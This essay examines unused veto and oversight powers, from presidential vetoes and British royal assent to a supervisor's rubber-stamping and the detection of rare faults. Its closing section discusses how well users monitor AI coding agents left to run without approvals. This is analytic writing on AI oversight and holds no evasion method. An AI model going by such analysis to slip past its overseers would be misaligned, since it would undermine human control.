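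### Why early presidents seldom used it

George Washington vetoed two bills in eight years, and John Adams and Thomas Jefferson vetoed none. Many historians think that presidents before Andrew Jackson, who took office in 1829, felt bound by a norm against vetoing a bill merely because they thought it unwise. Under this norm, they could veto a bill that was unconstitutional, intruded on the president's own powers, or was too badly drafted to carry out. Jefferson gave Washington similar advice about a bill to create a national bank, telling him to respect the legislature's judgement unless he was fairly clear that the Constitution did not allow the bill.

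Other scholars doubt that the norm explains much. Washington's second veto, which stopped Congress from disbanding two companies of cavalry, was partly an ordinary policy disagreement, since he thought the frontier needed them. Congress also passed fewer bills then, and perhaps drafted them more carefully. The Constitution's framers did not try to limit the grounds for a veto. Alexander Hamilton even expected presidents to be more willing to use a veto that Congress could override than an absolute one, since a man afraid to kill a law outright might not mind sending it back.

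McCarty (2002), in *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic*, offers a third explanation. He agrees that vetoes were unusually rare before 1829, even after allowing for the factors other scholars had cited, but he thinks elections caused the change. As more people took part in choosing presidents and political elites lost influence, both sides had more to gain from arguing in front of voters, and vetoes were a good way to do it.

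McCarty then tests whether the early presidents were weaker. If a norm had kept them from vetoing bills they disliked, such bills should have passed the House more often before 1829 than after it, but they did not. If this result is right, presidents who hardly ever vetoed anything influenced legislation about as much as their successors, as we would expect from the model on the line. But it is hard to know which bills a silent president disliked. Even for the Missouri Compromise of 1820, an agreement over slavery that scholars often cite as evidence of presidents' weakness, he writes only of James Monroe's "presumed opposition".

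A president who followed Jefferson's advice would have read each bill, asked whether it was constitutional, and let it through out of respect for Congress even if he disliked it. By almost any account, he would have been refraining from using his veto. But if Congress knew that he followed this rule, it had no need to adjust its policies to suit him. A president who announces that he will hardly ever use his veto may therefore be exercising careful judgement while giving up most of his influence, whereas one whom Congress fears may have a great deal of influence over bills he has never thought about.

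### Proposing and blocking

In the model, Congress proposes and the president can only accept or refuse. To see how much this limits him, we can swap their roles, so that he makes the one offer and Congress can only accept it or keep the law at 10. Congress prefers anything between 0 and 10 to the existing law. The president at 6 proposes 6 and gets it, whereas he got 2 when he had only a veto. The president at 4 gets 4 instead of 0. The swap makes no difference to the president at 11, since Congress won't accept anything above 10.

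The president's veto determines which bills are acceptable, but Congress chooses among them. A veto by itself can never get the president anything he prefers to the existing law. If he ends up better off, as the president at 4 does, it is because Congress happened to want something he liked too.

The same asymmetry appears in research on federal spending bills. According to Cameron and McCarty, Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins argue that the veto gives a president strong power when he wants to spend less than Congress and much less power when he wants to spend more. He can refuse a large sum and hold out for a smaller one, but if he wants a larger sum, refusing the bill takes him further from it.

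Like the treasurer, a president whose only power is the veto has no power of initiative, however often he uses it. Franklin Roosevelt sometimes asked his aides for "something I can veto" to remind members of Congress that they had to deal with him. Jefferson, despite his caution about the bank, once suggested that Washington look for bills to veto. Roosevelt took the initiative in his dealings with Congress, but he couldn't choose what its bills contained.

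Real presidents have other powers that make a veto more useful. In 2008 Congress passed a bill to prohibit waterboarding, an interrogation method widely regarded as torture, which the Central Intelligence Agency had used at the president's direction. Bush vetoed the bill, Congress failed to override him, and the method remained available. Cameron uses the case to show that a president can change policy through his agencies and then protect the change with his veto. On the line, a president at 6 who can move policy from 10 to 6 by giving an order will keep it there, because he can veto everything else. He does as well as if he could propose laws, though he takes the initiative by giving the order, and the veto only protects the result.

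### Concessions without a threat

The president at 6, who has made no threat, finds a bill at 2 on his desk. Signing it is clearly something he does. It is less clear whether he also helped move it from 0 to 2, which happened before it reached him.

The model can't settle this, because Congress's offer depends only on what it believes he will sign, whether or not that belief is true. If Congress thinks he is at 6 when he is really at 4, it still passes a bill at 2, and he gets a concession he would never have insisted on.

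One president at 6 may have followed the bill through its committees and privately decided to veto anything below 2. He is much like the assassin who watches the room and holds fire, and he can take some credit for Congress not passing a law below 2. Another president at 6 may never have heard of the bill, while members of Congress inferred from his campaign speeches what he would accept. He gets the same law through what Abizadeh calls elicitory power, so the concession is not his doing. But he differs from the godfather who gives no orders, because the Constitution requires Congress to send him the bill. If Congress had guessed wrong and passed 1, he would still have had ten days to decide for himself whether to veto it.

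In Matthews's model, Congress takes a president's silence to mean that it can have what it wants. The first president's silence therefore doesn't seem to be an exercise of power, even though Congress pays attention to it. A president who knows how Congress will read his silence may stay silent on purpose, but he is then communicating permission, which gives Congress no reason to move from 0 to 2. If a silent president gets a concession, it must be because of something Congress already believed about him.

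He may have earned that belief through earlier vetoes, as Trump seemed to plan in 2026, but other presidents do nothing to earn it. Cameron and McCarty describe a "honeymoon" effect, in which a Congress controlled by the other party is most accommodating early in a president's term. It knows that a new president has a lot to gain from looking tough, so it avoids sending him bills he would want to veto for that reason. Consistent with this, McCarty found that presidents' success with Congress declined over their terms when the other party controlled it, but not when their own did.

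A new president can therefore get concessions before he has read a bill, vetoed one or threatened to. Those concessions aren't his doing, since Congress would have written the same bills if he had done nothing in his first month.

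## A monarch whose veto has gone unused since 1708

Congress adjusts its bills for a new president because it thinks he might veto them. Few people at Westminster worry that the British monarch will do the same, although no bill becomes law without the monarch's assent. The last monarch to refuse it was Queen Anne, on 11 March 1708. (Some writers say 1707, because the English year then began on 25 March.)

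Both Houses of Parliament had passed the Scottish Militia Bill. Then a French fleet set out to invade Scotland in support of the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne. Anne's ministers feared that the militia created by the bill would be disloyal and advised her at the last minute to withhold assent, which she did. So even the last royal veto had the support of the monarch's ministers.

### How a bill gets assent today

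The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey says in *Constitutional monarchy and royal assent for government bills* (University of Sydney, 2019) that the monarch assents to bills as part of the normal paperwork, and that ministers do not, as many people believe, advise the monarch to assent at meetings of the Privy Council.

Finnis (2019), in *Royal Assent*, describes the procedure using Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary practice. A parliamentary clerk lists the bills that are ready, and the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, submits the list. The monarch then signs letters patent, a formal document that also needs the Great Seal. In a comment under Finnis's post, David Howarth replies that a non-political official handles all this in practice and that the minister has no discretion. He adds that the monarch can still assent in person, without a seal.

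A contract goes through if the treasurer does nothing for seven days, but a bill never becomes law unless the monarch assents. Each assent is therefore something the monarch does, though it may not involve any decision about whether to refuse.

### Does a power lapse through disuse?

According to the legal blog Head of Legal, the monarch is fully entitled in strict law to refuse assent, and a refused bill would not be law. Parliamentum's *No Discretion* (2011) argues instead that the power no longer exists because no sovereign has used it since Anne, and cites a Canadian government manual in support. It also quotes the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot, who said that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if the two Houses sent it to her.

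In 2013 the lawyers who draft the British government's bills published a pamphlet that lists giving or refusing assent among the Crown's existing powers, though it calls the right to refuse "theoretical".

Two centuries of disuse do not seem to have ended the royal veto. Craig (2019) reports in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent* that George V very nearly withheld assent from the Irish Home Rule Bill in 1914, until his ministers persuaded him not to. Craig also reports that monarchs have often refused bills from colonial legislatures. In 1980 the British government prepared to advise the Queen to refuse a bill from New South Wales, and the state's government let the bill lapse, much as Congress drops a bill it expects a president to veto.

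George V evidently thought he had a power to lose. But a king can have the legal power to refuse a bill without being able to block it for long. Suppose the King refused a bill tomorrow because he disliked it. The bill would not become law that day, but within days ministers would probably threaten to resign, the two Houses could pass the bill again, and many people would start asking whether Britain needed a king. The refusal would last only until he gave way. His legal power therefore passes Aristotle's test, which is whether anything would prevent a power from working, but his practical ability to block the bill probably does not.

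A king's willingness to veto a bill is separate from his ability to prevail if he did. He could be sure of winning such a confrontation and never want one, or he could badly want to refuse a bill and know that he would lose.

### What a convention does

British lawyers explain this gap between law and practice by a constitutional convention, a rule that people in government treat as binding although courts don't enforce it as law. Barber (2013), in *Can Royal Assent Be Refused on the Advice of the Prime Minister?*, reports Ivor Jennings's view that a convention has three elements: precedents, a belief among the people involved that a rule binds them, and a good reason for the rule.

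Assent is a duty because monarchs have come to believe they must give it, and because one unelected person should not overrule an elected Parliament. Three centuries without a refusal provide precedents, but these don't establish a duty on their own, since the record would look the same if every monarch since Anne had happened to like every bill.

A monarch who accepts the convention is unwilling to refuse assent. Even if she were willing, she would have little practical ability to refuse, because ministers, MPs and the public also accept the convention and would resist a refusal as a breach of the constitution. But the law still requires her assent, and no court or statute has taken away her power to withhold it. If people stopped believing in the convention, the veto could come back into use without any change in the law. Craig borrows a comparison from Twomey's work, in which such reserve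 powers are like a fire extinguisher that may hang unused for years but is there in an emergency. The comparison fits the legal power, but it leaves out the resistance she would meet if she tried to use it.

### Could ministers have told the Queen to refuse?

In January 2019 British constitutional lawyers began to argue about an emergency of this kind. The Commons had rejected the government's agreement on leaving the European Union by 230 votes, but had then kept the government in office by 325 votes to 306. Some backbench MPs were planning a bill to delay departure against the government's wishes. Governments usually control the Commons timetable, so bills they oppose rarely pass. The lawyers argued over whether ministers could stop this one, if it did pass, by advising the Queen to refuse assent.

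Craig thought ministers probably could advise the monarch to refuse assent. She exercises nearly all her legal powers on their advice, and several scholars had argued before Brexit that this included assent. The government had just survived a vote of no confidence, and MPs could still remove it if they objected to its advice. Craig also argued that ministers have to take the blame for what the monarch does, and that if she ignored their advice, critics could hold only her to account.

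Richard Ekins made a more limited claim for the Judicial Power Project, which he leads. He and Stephen Laws, formerly the government's most senior legislative drafter, had written that ministers might give such advice and that the Queen would arguably have to follow it, but they did not recommend giving it. They mainly objected that MPs were trying to make policy while leaving in office a government that opposed it. Ekins thinks the Commons can withdraw its confidence from a government altogether, but not on a single subject.

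On the other side, Mark Elliott argued in Public Law for Everyone's *Can the Government veto legislation by advising the Queen* (2019) that Craig's general rule doesn't apply to royal assent. The Queen needs advice only when it is unclear what she should do, and it is clear once both Houses have properly passed a bill. Otherwise a government could veto any bill it had failed to defeat in Parliament. Barber had reached the same conclusion six years earlier by considering the purpose of each rule. Following ministers' advice normally makes an unelected monarch's powers democratic, but here it would let a prime minister override Parliament. A group of public lawyers agreed in a letter to *The Times*, reproduced in Public Law for Everyone's *Royal Assent* (2019), calling the Queen's role at this stage "purely ceremonial".

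Twomey adds that in 1972 Alan McWhirter urged the Queen to refuse assent to the bill taking Britain into what became the European Union. Officials drafted a reply saying that she could not refuse bills that the Houses had passed and ministers had advised her to approve. They removed the reference to advice after the Lord Chancellor's Office found that ministers give none on assent. The record isn't entirely consistent, since a reader commenting on Barber's post quotes a 1954 statement by the Clerk of the Commons that submitting the list of bills implies advice to assent. But even implied advice to assent is different from a practice of advising refusal.

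Elliott and Barber seem to have the better argument. Craig is right that somebody must answer for a refusal, but that doesn't justify refusing assent. If the Queen assents, the majority that passed the bill can answer for it, and the disappointed MPs are those who lost the vote. Ekins is right that governing alongside a hostile majority is awkward, but as he says, ministers could have treated the bill as a vote of no confidence and sought an election.

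Parliament passed a bill in April and it became law. Crampin (2019), in *Precedent for Delaying Royal Assent*, wrote that the episode might become known as "the constitutional crisis that wasn't". That September the Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully suspended Parliament. Twomey, again writing for the Judicial Power Project, suggested that after this ruling, advice to refuse assent to a bill passed against the government's wishes might also be unlawful and so have no effect.

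### Whose refusal would it have been?

On Craig's view, the Queen would have withheld her signature, but the decision would have been her ministers'. On Elliott's view, she would have had to ignore their advice and sign, so she would have had no more choice than on Craig's. Ekins writes that there is good reason to think she can never refuse at her own discretion. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether ministers have a veto, but neither claimed that the Queen has one.

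Finnis argued that the Lord Chancellor could avoid involving the Queen by holding back the list of bills ready for royal assent until the parliamentary session ended and the bill lapsed. She would have received no advice and would have had nothing to approve or refuse. Howarth objected that a bill is ready for the list once both Houses have passed it, whatever the minister thinks. If Finnis is right, though, the bill would lapse because a minister deliberately did nothing, and it would be odd to call that a royal veto.

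If the Queen had been advised to refuse assent, she could still have had to make one decision herself. Eminent lawyers disagreed about which rule applied, so she would have had to judge between them. Nobody could have done this for her, because the dispute was about whose advice she should take.

### King's consent

Assent comes after Parliament has finished with a bill. King's consent, called Queen's consent until Charles III came to the throne in 2022, comes earlier and applies only to bills that affect the Crown's powers, property or private interests. A 2014 Commons committee report describes the procedure. Clerks in the two Houses decide whether a bill needs consent, and a government department then writes to the Palace. The department encloses two copies of the draft bill, sends a copy of its letter to the royal family's solicitors, and allows at least fourteen days for a reply. A minister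 usually announces consent late in the bill's passage, and without it the House can't vote on the relevant stage.

According to the committee, ministers control this apparent second royal veto. A request for consent implies a recommendation to grant it, so ministers don't ask when they don't want a bill to proceed. Backbench MPs can't ask for consent themselves and need a minister to arrange it. A minister can therefore block a backbencher's bill by not writing to request consent, and the monarch may never hear of it.

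According to The Conversation's *The Queen's gambit*, the committee said it had no evidence of anyone altering a bill as part of this process. But in February 2021 the *Guardian* published documents and reported that the Queen's private lawyer had successfully lobbied the government in the 1970s to change a draft law on company transparency to hide her wealth. The resulting law let the government exempt companies used by heads of state. The documents also show officials looking for ways to accommodate her before they had asked ministers, and the newspaper found three more cases of pressure from her solicitor or the Palace. Underwood (2021) reports that it counted at least 1,062 laws that had gone through the procedure since 1952, on subjects from caravans to the Scottish Parliament. A year later, the newspaper added at least 67 Scottish bills in *Queen's secret influence on Scottish law revealed*.

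According to The London Economic, the Palace replied that the sovereign's role is "purely formal", that she always consents when the government asks, and that any claim that she had blocked legislation is "simply incorrect". Even if all this is true, it does not answer the main charge, that her lawyer had got a bill changed. Paul Evans, who has written a report on such vetoes, told Legal Cheek in *Legal experts highlight need for reform* (2021) that consent is not a veto because the Queen could not stop a law. He thought she might have had some influence, and wondered whether it was any greater than that of big party donors.

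The count of 1,062 shows how often departments asked for consent, but it is weak evidence of how often the Palace wanted anything changed. The evidence for that is a handful of cases, and it is hard to tell how much the consent procedure contributed to them, since officials might have listened to the Queen's solicitor anyway. But the procedure gives her lawyers an early look at a bill and time to respond, which other wealthy landowners can't count on. Where her lawyers did get a change, they had asked for it, so these cases don't show an unused veto influencing a bill without any request from the Palace.

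Formal changes to the procedure have been small. In February 2015 the Commons Procedure Committee asked MPs to endorse a practice under which ministers need not announce consent again when a bill carries over into a new session. UK Parliament's *Impact of Queen's consent on legislative process* (2014) calls consent a matter of parliamentary procedure, so the two Houses could presumably make much larger changes.

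### Signing the list

An ordinary bill is not law until the King assents to it, so his assent is more than a ceremony. But a king who accepts the convention of assenting does not decide against refusal each time, because, like Clarke beside the wet paint, he has no doubt to settle. He may have resolved when he came to the throne to sign whatever Parliament sent him, and that resolution can cover bills he has never read.

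The King's position is most like that of an official who announces an election result. She has to announce it and knows what the announcement does, but she doesn't choose the winner. Routine assent is likewise an intentional act that carries out a duty, and the duty leaves the King nothing to decide about the bill. He could breach that duty, as she could announce the wrong name, but this doesn't mean he considers doing so. George V did consider refusing assent to the Home Rule bill in 1914, so when he gave it he was also refraining from using the veto. We have no reason to think he was doing so when he signed hundreds of other bills.

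## A supervisor who can stop the work

A supervisor who lets every job through is harder to judge than a king who signs every bill, because everyone expects the king to sign, while the supervisor's employer pays her to stop bad jobs. Suppose Ines runs the repairs office of a small railway. Her engineers decide how to mend each bridge or drain, and she can stop any job before the crew sets out. She has let the last hundred go ahead. She may have read all hundred plans and found nothing worth stopping, or she may have stopped reading them. She may also have noticed things she disliked and decided not to act.

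### Why a good supervisor might hold back

A supervisor can have a good reason not to intervene. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided. A supervisor can have formal authority without real authority. If her subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, she will usually approve his proposals, and he then has real authority.

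In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. At the start neither knows what any project is worth, and some are so bad that neither would choose one at random. Each can try to find out. The subordinate's effort, e, is the probability that he learns what all the projects are worth, and E is the same probability for the superior. If she finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he recommends. If only he finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because her own guess would probably be worse.

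The subordinate's effort therefore makes a difference only when the superior is uninformed. If he gains b from getting his favourite project, a little more effort is worth (1 − E)b to him, and he keeps adding effort until its marginal cost reaches that amount:

(1 − E)b = marginal cost of effort

Suppose b is 0.8 and effort e costs the subordinate e²/2, so its marginal cost is e. If the superior never looks into the projects, he chooses an effort of 0.8. If she has a 0.5 chance of finding out for herself, his effort falls to 0.4. He finds a good project half as often because he knows she will ignore what he found half the time.

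She can do better by checking less, but only if his interests are close to hers. Suppose her favourite project is worth 1 to her and his is worth 0.9 to her on average. If she leaves everything to him, she can expect 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If she checks for herself half the time, she can expect 0.5 from those occasions and 0.18 from the others, or 0.68 in total, and she has also spent time checking. But if his favourite is worth only 0.5 to her, she can expect 0.40 from leaving everything to him and 0.60 from checking half the time.

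The argument also applies only to some kinds of work. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In those models, more checking makes people behave better. Ines might get more inventive repairs by letting her engineers choose their own methods, but she has no such reason to check less if they are tempted to skip a safety test.

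In the model, the superior can also replace the subordinate's project with her own, which someone with only a veto cannot do. If Ines can only block plans, her reading them will discourage her engineers only to the extent that they expect her to block plans they care about.

A superior who wants to encourage initiative still has to convince her subordinate that she will hold back. Once she knows which project she prefers, she will be tempted to insist on it, and if they dealt with each other only once, she always would. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only when a project would harm her. They rightly distinguish this voluntary restraint from rubber-stamping, because she knows what she is letting through.

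She could also take on so many subordinates that she has no time to look closely at any of them. Aghion and Tirole show that in their model the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded, meaning that one more employee would cost more than he brought in if nobody else changed their behaviour. The overload is worthwhile because it assures subordinates that their efforts won't be wasted. A promise to stay away in the afternoons would be less convincing, since nothing would hold her to it.

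These two superiors might overrule equally few people, but the one with the reputation reads a plan, sees that she would have done it differently, and decides not to stop it. The overloaded one may have chosen her workload sensibly, but she hasn't read the plan and so has made no decision about it.

A supervisor may have other reasons for letting a flawed job continue. In a variant of the model, the subordinate can start without approval, and the superior can stop the work later at some loss. She then steps in only if letting the work continue would lose her more than stopping it. If Ines sees a better way to mend a drain after the crew has dug up the track, she may rightly say nothing. Aghion and Tirole also find that the more urgent a decision is, the less time the superior spends investigating before she approves it.

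They suggest counting how often superiors overrule people as one way to measure who has real authority, but warn that subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be overruled. They also report that some legal specialists think courts should hold directors and parent companies more liable for harm when they oversee fewer activities. That seems fair, since a director with two subsidiaries has less excuse for not knowing what one of them was doing than a director with fifty.

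### Missing what rarely appears

Ines may never have decided to look less closely. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch. He had them watch a pointer move round a dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Noyes, in a short history of this research, writes that people did better with shorter sessions, breaks and feedback, and for a while with amphetamines.

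A double step is over in a moment, so someone who looks away misses it for good, but Ines's plans stay on her desk until she has finished with them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, too, the image stays in view until the reader moves on. Experiments show that people miss rare things even when the evidence stays in front of them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked twelve people to look for tools among overlapping, see-through pictures of objects. Each display stayed on the screen until the person answered. The researchers varied how often a tool was present.

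| Pictures containing a tool | Pictures each person searched | Tools each person could find | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 7% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 16% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 30% |

People searched ten times as many pictures in the last condition, so tiredness or boredom may explain some of the difference between the last two rows. But neither can explain the difference between the first two rows, where the number of pictures was the same.

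Experts are affected too. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested specialists who read mammograms, first in their clinical work, where cancer is rare, and also in a setting where it was common. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, the specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 per cent of the same cancers in the other setting. They therefore had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed in the clinic.

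The problem gets worse when a target is extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, and players spotted them in only 27 per cent of the cases where they were present, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, one in a hundred of Ines's plans may contain an error, but she might see the wrong grade of steel only once in ten years.

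Researchers disagree about how far these misses are failures to see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people sometimes get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and give that answer too soon. In one set of experiments, participants could catch such mistakes if they were allowed to correct their last answer. But in other researchers' experiments with realistic images of luggage, allowing corrections did not remove the effect. Similarly, a supervisor might move on to the next file before she has time to doubt the last one, or she might look straight at a fault and not recognise it.

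Eye tracking can separate searchers who never look near a target from those who look at it without recognising it. Wolfe (2024) reports that most misses in a basic search task seem to be random, regardless of where the target is or how the other items are arranged. If so, someone who is trying hard can miss something today that she would have found yesterday. One bad plan that got past Ines is therefore weak evidence that she wasn't reading. It also means that attention is a matter of degree. She could open every file, intend to stop anything dangerous, and still search less thoroughly than in her first month because she has found nothing in all that time.

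A machine that has usually been right gives its supervisor another reason to expect no problems. Researchers call it "complacency" when the supervisor checks the machine too little as a result. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied how people search for rare cancers with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. When the software marks nothing, both the absence of marks and the rarity of cancer give the reader reason to think the image is clear.

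Looking less closely at an unmarked image isn't always complacent, though. If the software finds most cancers, an unmarked image is less likely to contain one, and the reader may do better to spend her time elsewhere. She is complacent if she relies on the software more than its record justifies. To tell whether she does, an observer would need to know how often the software misses a cancer and how well she does on the ones it missed. Counting her disagreements with the software would not be enough, since she could be checking its work and still agree with good software nearly all the time.

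### Guns that were never in the bag

Airports need to know which security officers, known as screeners, are paying attention before a real bomb arrives, so many use threat image projection. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns soon afterwards whether he caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system in detail.

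Planting threat images lets screeners see threats more often and gives them feedback that their work otherwise lacks, both of which may help them search better. It also lets their employer score them. Under European Union rules, a screener at many airports who catches too few planted images must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88 per cent of the planted images, but these may be easier to spot than real threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and after the researchers corrected for having included extra missed images, 34 per cent showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. These problems appeared in 65 per cent of images with the threat added to loose items in a tray,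 but only 8 per cent of those with the threat added to a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws could score well while becoming worse at finding real weapons.

Scores on planted images can therefore differ from performance on real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88 per cent come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how misleading the planted images are. But the gap is too large to treat a good score on planted images as proof of good screening.

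The evidence is mixed on whether planted targets improve people's searching. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* asked people to look for a rare letter T among Ls. People missed fewer Ts when the researchers scattered extra trials with known targets through the task and told them how they had done. In another experiment, the target could be a T or an O, and people improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra trials. An airport that plants mostly guns might therefore do little to help screeners detect bombs.

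Wolfe and others had earlier tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also made them report more targets that weren't there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* has since added the two possible remedies named in its title. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding planted cases to breast screening made readers no better at finding cancers than having each image screened twice.

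Employers often add a second checker, but Aghion and Tirole's model suggests one reason this may not help. If several owners share the profit from a project, each has less to gain from looking into it and may leave the checking to the others. On plausible assumptions about the burden of checking, the chance that at least one of them is informed about the project then falls. Two supervisors who can each stop the railway's work might stop fewer bad jobs than Ines would alone, if each assumes that the other has read the plan.

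### What a hundred quiet jobs show

Ines's employer can use a planted fault to learn about her even if it doesn't make her more attentive. To see how much he could learn, suppose he thinks she is equally likely to be attentive or inattentive, and one job in a hundred has a serious fault. An attentive supervisor stops 90 per cent of faulty jobs, an inattentive one stops 10 per cent, and neither stops a sound job.

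1. On any one job, an attentive supervisor has a 0.9 per cent chance of stopping the work, and an inattentive one has a 0.1 per cent chance.
2. The chance of a hundred jobs without a stop is 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 0.40, if she is attentive. It is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, if she is not.
3. Since the employer began at even odds, the probability that she is attentive is now 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.90), or about 0.31.
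4. He slips a faulty plan into her pile and she stops it. An attentive supervisor was nine times as likely to do so, which raises the probability to about 0.80.

If she had let the planted fault through, the probability would have fallen from 0.31 to about 0.05. He would need about 270 more quiet jobs to learn as much from her silence alone.

The silence is only weak evidence against Ines. Attentive supervisors stop more jobs, but a hundred jobs contain one faulty job on average and often none, so a good supervisor could easily have nothing to stop. The answer doesn't depend much on the 90 per cent figure. If the rarity of faults makes even attentive supervisors miss more of them, and they catch only 70 per cent, as people did with the rarest tools in Wolfe's experiment, the two probabilities become 0.35 and 0.79.

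The quality of the engineers matters more. If only one job in a thousand is faulty, a hundred jobs without a stop lower the probability that Ines is attentive only from 0.50 to 0.48. With excellent engineers, her record would be nearly the same whether or not she read the plans. The treasurer's two hundred approvals are just as hard to interpret, because we don't know how good the board is. If one in a hundred of its contracts is bad, the probability that she is attentive is 0.17 on the same figures; if one in a thousand is bad, it is 0.46.

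Ines may also be holding back on purpose. Suppose an attentive supervisor notices 90 per cent of faults but stops the job in only a third of those cases, because she wants her engineers to learn from the rest. After a hundred quiet jobs, the probability that she is attentive would then be 0.45. A planted fault could mislead her employer, since she might see it, judge it minor and let it pass. He would have to plant a fault that would certainly make her stop the job, or find out what she noticed as well as what she stopped.

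One way to do that is to have her write a line about every plan, including those she approves. "The second pump isn't needed, but it does no harm" is hard to write without having read the plan, and the employer can check it. Such notes show that she was aware of the option and had a reason, two things that distinguish a decision not to act from passivity. "Looks fine" shows neither, and after a hundred plans she may write little more than that. The notes also take time, and engineers who know that she comments on everything may feel less free to choose their own methods.

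Planting faults also has drawbacks. A supervisor who stops every job will catch all of them, so her employer also has to count the sound jobs she stops. If she learns about the test, she may read more carefully for a month, and he will have measured her attention at its best. If he never tells her, he has to make sure that somebody withdraws any faulty plan she approves, or a crew may build it.

### Letting a coding agent run

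Some programmers now supervise AI agents, programs that write and run code on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied use of the company's agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and writes that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which sounds like Frankfurt's driver. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the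 same figures as showing that experienced users don't step in much more often. Anthropic's reading is plausible, since people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, but an interruption isn't always a response to a mistake. In the company's own sample, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing context or a correction, 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some were because people wanted to do the next step themselves. These users also have more than a veto, because they give the agent its tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that they make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The interruptions do show that some experienced users are watching at least some of the time. They show much less about someone who lets the agent work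 for forty minutes without interrupting, since she could have been following every change or not watching at all.
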